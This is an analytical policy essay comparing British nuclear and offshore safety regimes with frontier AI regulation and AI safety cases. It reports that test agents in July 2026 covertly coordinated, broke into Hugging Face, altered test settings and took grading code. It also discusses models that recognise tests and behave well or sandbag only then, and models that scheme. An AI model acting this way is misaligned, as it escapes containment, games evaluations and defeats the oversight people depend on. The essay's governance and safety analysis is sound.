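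A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

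The two accounts are compatible, because a broad clause can have a modest official purpose. How much power officials get will depend on the regulations made under the clause. Even on Smith's reading, the power would depend on who used a model. A developer whose most dangerous system was still in its own laboratory might not be supplying it to any British hospital or power company, and so might fall outside the regime.

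Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that regulation could delay British access to foreign models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law cannot have caused the 7%. The higher EU figure is better evidence that regulation delays or prevents releases, though it doesn't separate the effect of the AI Act from that of the EU's other laws.

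#### A proposal for licensing

Campaigners want Britain to copy the older regimes more fully. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI into a statutory regulator that would issue three kinds of licence:

- A **training licence** for developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Applicants would have to explain how they would reduce risks and shut a system down.
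- A **compute licence** for data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would have to know who their customers were.
- An **application licence** for companies building products on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they did not add significant capabilities.

A board could order models and applications to be shut down. The training licence would be a hold point before the developer spent its money, much like ONR's control over the pouring of a reactor's first concrete.

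ControlAI would also ban any system for which nobody could make a robust safety case, along with any AI that surpasses humans at general tasks or improves other AI systems. No safety argument could overcome the last two bans. Read literally, the ban on AI that improves other AI would cover even a developer that used one model to check another's training data. The brief says the government has promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but the government had not done so by November 2026.

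### The European Union can restrict a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission the strongest powers over frontier models of any authority discussed here. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a severe risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

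The European Commission's powers over AI resemble inspection and prohibition more than permissioning. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice sends the Commission a report on a new model's risks, but can release the model without waiting for the Commission to accept the report. The Commission must find a problem and then act, whereas an offshore operator cannot start until the regulator is satisfied.

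A developer that refuses to sign the code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing is therefore closer to choosing a recognised way to comply than to making a voluntary promise.

### American states require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

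SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable to some extent, because the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. The rules Sellafield broke were similar, except that ONR had approved Sellafield's plan, whereas no official approves a developer's framework. A developer can therefore write a weak framework and comply with it fully. The penalty is also small, since one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face these duties.

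New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, leaving a law that relies on disclosure.

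The federal government has moved away from compulsory reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or the courts, not an executive order, can override those laws. Federal scientists test some models by agreement with developers. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

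The table separates duties to disclose information from powers to act on it, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Authority | What developers must disclose | Can officials demand access to a model? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Nothing | No | No |
| European Commission | Risk documentation and serious incidents | Yes | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers need no prior permission |
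| California, under SB 53 | A safety framework, reports on new models, and critical incidents | No | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | No |
| US federal government | Nothing under a general frontier AI law | Only by agreement | It has no general licensing power |

Governments have other laws that might apply in some cases, such as export controls or consumer protection. But officials would first have to show that the law covered the problem, which an HSE inspector who finds a leaking compressor does not have to do.

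### The July 2026 break-in as a test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

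Even if the tests had taken place in Britain, HSE would have struggled to stop them under existing law. Its inspectors can issue a prohibition notice only where there is a risk of serious personal injury, and a break-in at a software platform does not obviously create one. The comparison is therefore with a hypothetical inspector who has the same kinds of power as a nuclear or offshore inspector, but over harm from AI.

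#### Before the test

Under a rule like nuclear licence condition 22, which covers experiments, OpenAI would have had to classify the test by its importance to safety. The inspector could have set a hold point and asked for evidence that the agents could not reach each other or the internet. An operating rule could have required the company to stop the test as soon as any agent left its enclosure.

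Even so, the inspector might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI might have classified the test as routine because it was not releasing anything. The inspector might also have believed a written description of the isolation, much as officials visited Piper Alpha weeks before the disaster and missed obvious faults. The inspector would have needed to try to break out of the enclosure, or make someone else try.

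#### After the break-in

Inspection powers would have made a clearer difference afterwards. An inspector could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs and the exact versions of the agents, made engineers answer questions, and examined the company's systems without its consent. A prohibition notice could have stopped similar tests at once. Under a direction like the one at Dounreay, OpenAI would then have needed permission to resume them. If the company had broken its operating rules, prosecutors could have charged it without proving that the attack caused serious damage.

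The authorities' actual responses were slower. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Anthropic had also disclosed agents escaping from tests. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In Britain, the Cabinet Office announced in October that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

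These were questions, plans and a lawsuit, not an order to stop the tests until OpenAI had shown it could contain its agents.

The legal position was also uncertain. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the break-in. The AI Act excludes research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts such tests. If they are right, the strongest of the current laws does not cover the stage when this accident happened, whereas a nuclear licence covers a plant before it has supplied any electricity.

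California's reporting duty may not fit either. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. That exclusion might not apply to a test of hacking ability, which was not necessarily designed to provoke deception. Even then, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had grown. Offshore operators have the simpler duty of reporting significant gas leaks, whether or not anyone can say how close the leaks came to causing a disaster.

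### Safety cases without powers to enforce them

Disclosure can be useful even without the power to block a release. If governments required safety cases before taking that power, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, officials would gain practice in reviewing the arguments before anyone had to rely on their judgement. They would also learn which safeguards the leading companies used, and could use that knowledge to write rules for less advanced developers.

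An AI regulator has good reason to start early. HSE had to recruit and train its offshore assessors while companies were already preparing hundreds of safety cases. An AI regulator that started early could make its first mistakes on cases that no regulatory decision depended on. But officials would learn only what developers chose to tell them, unless they could at least demand access to the model and its test records. Reading polished safety cases without checking any of them against a model would mostly teach officials how companies write them.

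Buhl and colleagues described such a requirement as an extension of the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order. Trump revoked that order about three months after they published their paper. Officials gain lasting experience from a reporting duty only if it stays in force, and an ordinary law is harder to remove than an executive order.

Publishing safety cases also lets outsiders find mistakes, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did. Customers could then avoid a model with a weak safety case, and journalists could ask about it. These pressures work best when customers bear the risk themselves, and are weaker when a model works well for the customer but endangers someone else.

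#### Using a safety case in court

Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining safety cases with liability. After an accident, a court or regulator could use the safety case to judge whether the developer had been negligent. If the safety case claimed that the agents were isolated, but nobody had checked this, a victim's lawyers would have strong evidence of negligence.

For the same reason, the developer's lawyers might want the document to admit as little as possible. An engineer who writes that a safeguard fails one time in fifty helps the company fix it, but also helps a future claimant. The 1974 Act deals with a similar problem in interviews by preventing prosecutors from using compelled answers against the person who gave them. AI law could give some protection to honest admissions of weakness if the developer acted on them.

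Nuclear law relies less on proving fault. According to ONR, a site operator is strictly liable for injury, property damage and significant environmental harm from a nuclear accident, within limits set by law, for up to 30 years. It must also have approved insurance or other funds, normally from the date of its licence. A victim therefore does not have to show a flaw in the safety case, and is likely to be paid even if the operator runs out of money.

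An AI law could require developers to carry insurance for moderate accidents, as nuclear operators do. Insurers would then have a reason to read safety cases critically and charge more for weak ones. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions, and compensation would not help the people killed. An AI law would therefore also need powers to prevent accidents, like the ONR licence that a nuclear operator needs in addition to insurance.

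#### A company can move its own limit

The strongest objection to safety cases without enforcement is that the company decides what its own case has to prove. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, though it still commits to publishing plans and risk reports.

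Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This may be true, and the objection does not depend on bad faith. Under the old policy, a safety case would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards met a standard, and the stated consequence of failure was a pause. Under the new policy, the same evidence could lead to a published report and continued training.

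SB 53 would make such a change visible but would not prevent it. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so readers can compare the two versions and criticise the reasons. At Hunterston, by contrast, EDF had to persuade ONR that a core with more cracks was safe before the reactor could run again. EDF also had commercial reasons to want a higher limit, but ONR had the final say, and it eventually accepted EDF's argument.

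Anthropic's reasoning also supports giving someone that final say over every developer. A company that fears losing ground by pausing alone has less to fear if its competitors must meet the same standard. Every operator in the British North Sea faced the same deadline in November 1995, so none could gain an advantage there by running without an accepted safety case.

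## Whether the conditions behind the regimes hold for frontier AI

Even a regulator with the final say needs a substantive safety argument to assess. The case for borrowing from older industries assumes that their methods carry over to AI, which depends on whether AI shares the conditions in which those industries used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) names three such conditions: well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. The British regimes also came to have records of past failures, regulators able to challenge an operator, and a manageable number of duty holders that could afford to prepare safety cases.

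In 2024, Buhl and colleagues drew up a different list, which sets out conditions in which safety cases are preferable to specific rules. The table compares their judgements about frontier AI with the position in late 2026.

| Condition favouring safety cases | Judgement in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts don't know which precise rules would work | Likely | Still true of most safeguards, less so of protecting model weights |
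| Rules are hard to change once made | Not rated separately | Varies; the EU put much of its detail in a code, outside the AI Act itself |
| Developers know much more than officials | Likely | Still true, though developers are often unsure too |
| The activity is very risky | Possible | Better supported, since AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked other systems |
| There are few developers | Likely, but may not last | True of the most capable models |
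| Developers can afford the cost | Likely | True of money, less so of time |

Most of these judgements have held up, and the one about risk now looks too cautious. But the list only compares safety cases with rules. Novelty counts in favour of safety cases because officials cannot write good rules for a technology nobody understands well. It also makes it hard for a developer to write a good safety case, so safety cases could be better than rules and still be inadequate.

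### A fixed boundary and a fixed use

A production platform stands in one place, handles oil and gas from known wells, and does much the same job for decades. A nuclear licence is likewise tied to a single site. Companies had to work to keep their descriptions of these boundaries accurate, and the description in the Nimrod's safety case was inaccurate.

Frontier AI developers usually release a model to many users for almost any purpose. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every way such a model could cause harm. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. For example, a developer could argue that a model is safe for checking a bank's software if it has no internet access and an engineer approves every change. That use is much closer to the operation of an offshore platform, but the developer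 would have to give up many of the uses that make a general-purpose model valuable.

The setting also affects test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results from one format did not predict the size of the gap. Many safety tests use multiple-choice questions or single exchanges, while customers increasingly run models inside software that lets them plan and use tools. A developer therefore needs to test each of the main ways people will use the model.

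### How it fails, and how often

Engineers at Hunterston B understood how cracks in the graphite core could make the reactor unsafe. Enough cracking could distort the core and obstruct the control rods that shut the reactor down, so EDF could set a limit on cracks and count them. An AI developer cannot inspect a model and count the faults that might make it misbehave.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". By a leading developer's own account, this condition does not yet hold.

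A developer can partly avoid the problem by arguing that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, because then it matters less why the model behaves as it does. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to make this argument, and expected it to stop working as models improved. That had begun to happen for biological weapons by 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Those companies needed to argue that their safeguards worked, which is harder to show than that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

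The detailed record of hydrocarbon releases had only just begun when the first offshore safety cases were written, so they could not draw on it. But engineers already had long experience with valves, pumps and pipes, and a valve's failure rate on one platform is a reasonable guide to how often the same type of valve will fail on another.

AI companies have only begun to collect comparable information. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). These incidents are useful examples, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many times the models ran and how thoroughly the company looked for incidents. Even a good rate for one model might be a poor guide to its successor, which may fail in new ways.

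### When a model can recognise a test

An engineer tests a pressure vessel by filling it with water and pumping it above its working pressure. A weak weld gives way at that pressure. The test can mislead, for instance if the vessel corrodes afterwards, but the vessel does not become stronger because it is being tested.

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. It could act safely only when the situation looks like a test, or deliberately do badly when a test measures a dangerous ability. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations could teach a model to behave well only there, even if nobody intends it.

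Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would sabotage work in real use. Each test exposes a dangerous model 90% of the time, and a safe model always passes. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous after it passes, first if a dangerous model cannot recognise the tests, and then if there is an 80% chance that it can recognise them all and behave well.

| Tests passed | No recognition | 80% chance of recognition |
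|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 8.2% |

Passing three tests makes it almost a thousand times less likely that a model is dangerous, provided the model cannot recognize that it is being tested. If it can, the developer learns very little from the results, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help because the model could recognize those too. Safety engineers therefore cannot gain confidence by repeating such tests, as they normally would.

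How well models can tell tests from real use depends on the test. Researchers at AISI had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that the models were barely better than chance at telling records of ordinary tasks in the test software from records of real use. But the two models compared could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use when asked. This suggests that the models recognised the tests more from the scenarios than from the software. If so, the tests that matter most for safety may be the easiest to recognise, because they must give the model a chance to do something seriously wrong.

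A model that can spot tests when asked may not do so unprompted, and the AISI researchers said only that the issue complicated their results. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Developers can make tests more realistic, monitor models in use, or look for evidence inside the model that does not depend on its behaviour. Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases to rely increasingly on this internal evidence, but were unsure whether researchers would find robust ways to produce it. Developers can also assume that a model is hostile and test whether their controls would stop it. They then do not need to trust the model's good behaviour, but the test still depends on someone trying hard to get past the controls.

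### Review intervals and the pace of AI

Under the 1992 regulations, offshore companies resubmitted their safety cases every three years. The current regulations require a thorough review at least every five years. These intervals suit equipment that ages slowly and rarely changes unless someone decides to change it.

AI abilities grow much faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow at that rate over several regulatory intervals.

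| Interval | Where it comes from | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ONR's usual planning time for a permission | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | An example Buhl and colleagues give of how long an AI safety case might remain valid | About 100 times |
| 3 years | Offshore resubmission under the 1992 regulations | About 1,000 times |
| 5 years | Offshore review today | About 100,000 times |

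The larger figures show how badly the intervals fit and are not forecasts, since the trend may slow or speed up. The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

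The comparison with offshore reviews is a little unfair, because a safety case covers one model and the trend is across many. A released model does not become a hundred times better in two years by itself. Its developer would write a new safety case for its successor, as an oil company does for a new platform. But users can get more out of an existing model with better prompts and tools. Buhl and colleagues' example safety case therefore includes a margin for a year of such improvements, and requires a new safety case once the model exceeds that margin. This requirement works better than a fixed review date, and resembles the offshore rule that a material change needs a new acceptance.

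Rapid change is a bigger problem for the people who judge safety cases. Offshore inspectors could spend years learning how platforms fail and apply that knowledge to the next safety case. An AI assessor may have only months before a more capable model arrives, with new abilities and perhaps new ways to fail. Tests also become less useful, because once a model can complete every task in a test, the test can't measure the limit of its abilities.

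### Who can challenge the developer

HSE's assessors could challenge an operator about mooring lines or fire protection because they understood the equipment and could demand information about it. Buhl and colleagues treat the regulator's capacity as no reason to prefer either rules or safety cases, since officials need it both to write rules and to review safety cases. That comparison is fair, but a regulator without enough capacity should not rely on either.

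In autumn 2026, METR examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. METR had seen the evidence withheld from the public, much as ONR can see details that a nuclear company does not publish.

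More worrying for a regulator, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A regulator can order a company to disclose what it knows, but that does not help if the company does not know the answer. This also weakens the case for making developers responsible because they know more than the regulator, since they may still not know enough to answer the hardest questions.

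AISI has some of the expertise Britain needs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that government cannot manage AI safety without people who have the right skills, and wanted AISI's access to talent protected. Such people can also work for the developers, which makes it difficult for a regulator to recruit them.

The small number of duty holders is more favourable to a safety case regime. HSE had to judge 225 safety cases for existing installations in its first round, whereas Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Even if each company released several models a year, a regulator could concentrate on a small group. The leading companies can also afford good safety cases and outside reviews.

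But the older regulators also had physical control over the hazard. An oil company that disliked British law could leave, but the oilfield would stay in British waters. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Many of the Chinese models have openly released weights, cost little to use, and are hard to control after release. A British regulator could thoroughly examine the few companies willing to deal with it while people in Britain used models it had never examined.

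### A safety case from design to retirement

If tests at the end of development provide weak evidence, a developer needs evidence from earlier stages. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover design, training, release and use until the developer withdraws the system.

Their example safety case considers how a model could lead to catastrophe by deceiving its developers about its aims or by helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. For the weapons risk, the developer would first check the training data for dangerous information. It might filter some out, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then add other safeguards because refusal training is imperfect. Finally, a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

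This would require several changes at an AI company:

- Someone would have to identify hazards before training began, early enough to change the data or the design.
- Staff would have to record why they made each important choice and which safeguards they rejected.
- The developer would have to keep checking its claims after release, for example by comparing a refusal method's actual success rate with the rate it predicted.
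- One argument would have to connect all the stages, so that a change in training prompted a fresh look at the safeguards used at release.

Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton and colleagues at AISI for proposing a separate safety case for initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. That is a fair warning, but separate documents can still form a single argument. ONR receives different reports for construction, commissioning and operation, and the licensee has to keep them consistent. An AI developer could do the same, with a hold point after each stage.

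OpenAI has moved some way towards this. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet American and European rules, and says the framework's risk assessment applies to released models but only some internal ones. The guidelines it published in September go further. They call for structured safety documentation before OpenAI continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

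According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. It should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. A member of another team has to write a dissenting report, which partly addresses the worry that authors look only for evidence of safety. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

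These commitments are more concrete than those in most AI safety frameworks, and the company says it is putting them into practice. But they start at reinforcement learning, after a developer has chosen the model's basic design and most of its data. Feakins and colleagues would want the argument to begin before those choices. Also, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

A fuller record of training would show that developers took care, but the evidence that their measures worked would still be weak. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a model schemed less partly because it recognised the tests, the real improvement would be smaller than the measured one.

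If a developer releases a model's weights openly, a safety case covering the system's whole life may never end, because the developer cannot retire copies that other people hold.

### The replies from novelty

Supporters of AI safety cases can accept most of these differences and still defend the method. Buhl and colleagues prefer a flexible goal precisely because frontier AI is new. A duty to show that a model is safe enough would still apply after a rule requiring today's best test had become useless.

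This is a good argument against relying only on detailed rules. It is less persuasive as an argument that safety cases will work, because goal-setting assumes that the company can find a way to meet the goal. Offshore officials did not know the best fire protection for every platform, but the operators' engineers could work it out. Neither officials nor developers yet have a reliable way to meet a safety goal for a model that might conceal its aims.

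Supporters can also point out that Britain began licensing commercial reactors when the technology was new, before its first commercial power stations were finished. The Windscale fire started while staff were heating the core to release energy stored in its graphite, a process they did not fully understand. If regulators had waited until reactors were well understood, they would have had no licensing system through which to gain that understanding.

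The history supports starting early, with two qualifications. First, Britain allowed for its ignorance by building its first nuclear stations away from large towns. The nearest AI equivalent is to limit who can use a model and what it can reach until there is good evidence about how it behaves. Second, reactors ran for decades, so engineers could study a design as it aged and improve its safety case with what they learned. AI developers replace their models too quickly for anyone to study them for that long.

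The strongest reply is that a developer that cannot make an adequate safety case should not release the model. Buhl and colleagues write that the hardest technical problems must be solved before deploying sufficiently dangerous systems, but not before using safety cases. On this view, the missing knowledge is not a defect in the method. A safety case assumes a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so failing to make the case is the correct result when nobody can show that the system is safe.

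That follows if reviewers can recognise an inadequate argument. People approved the Nimrod's inadequate safety case even though it dealt with familiar pipes and fuel. Reviewers of an AI safety case would find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely looks complete, especially if its test results came from a model that recognised the tests. Buhl and colleagues also note in a footnote that a system might be safe even though nobody can write a convincing argument for it, but they find such cases hard to imagine in practice. If such cases do occur, the public would lose the benefits of some safe models, which may be acceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic.

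The reply also assumes that a developer will stop, or that someone can make it stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said in a report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. A leading developer can therefore hold back a model when the evidence is poor, even under commercial pressure, but OpenAI itself set the standard, judged the evidence and decided when a later version was ready.
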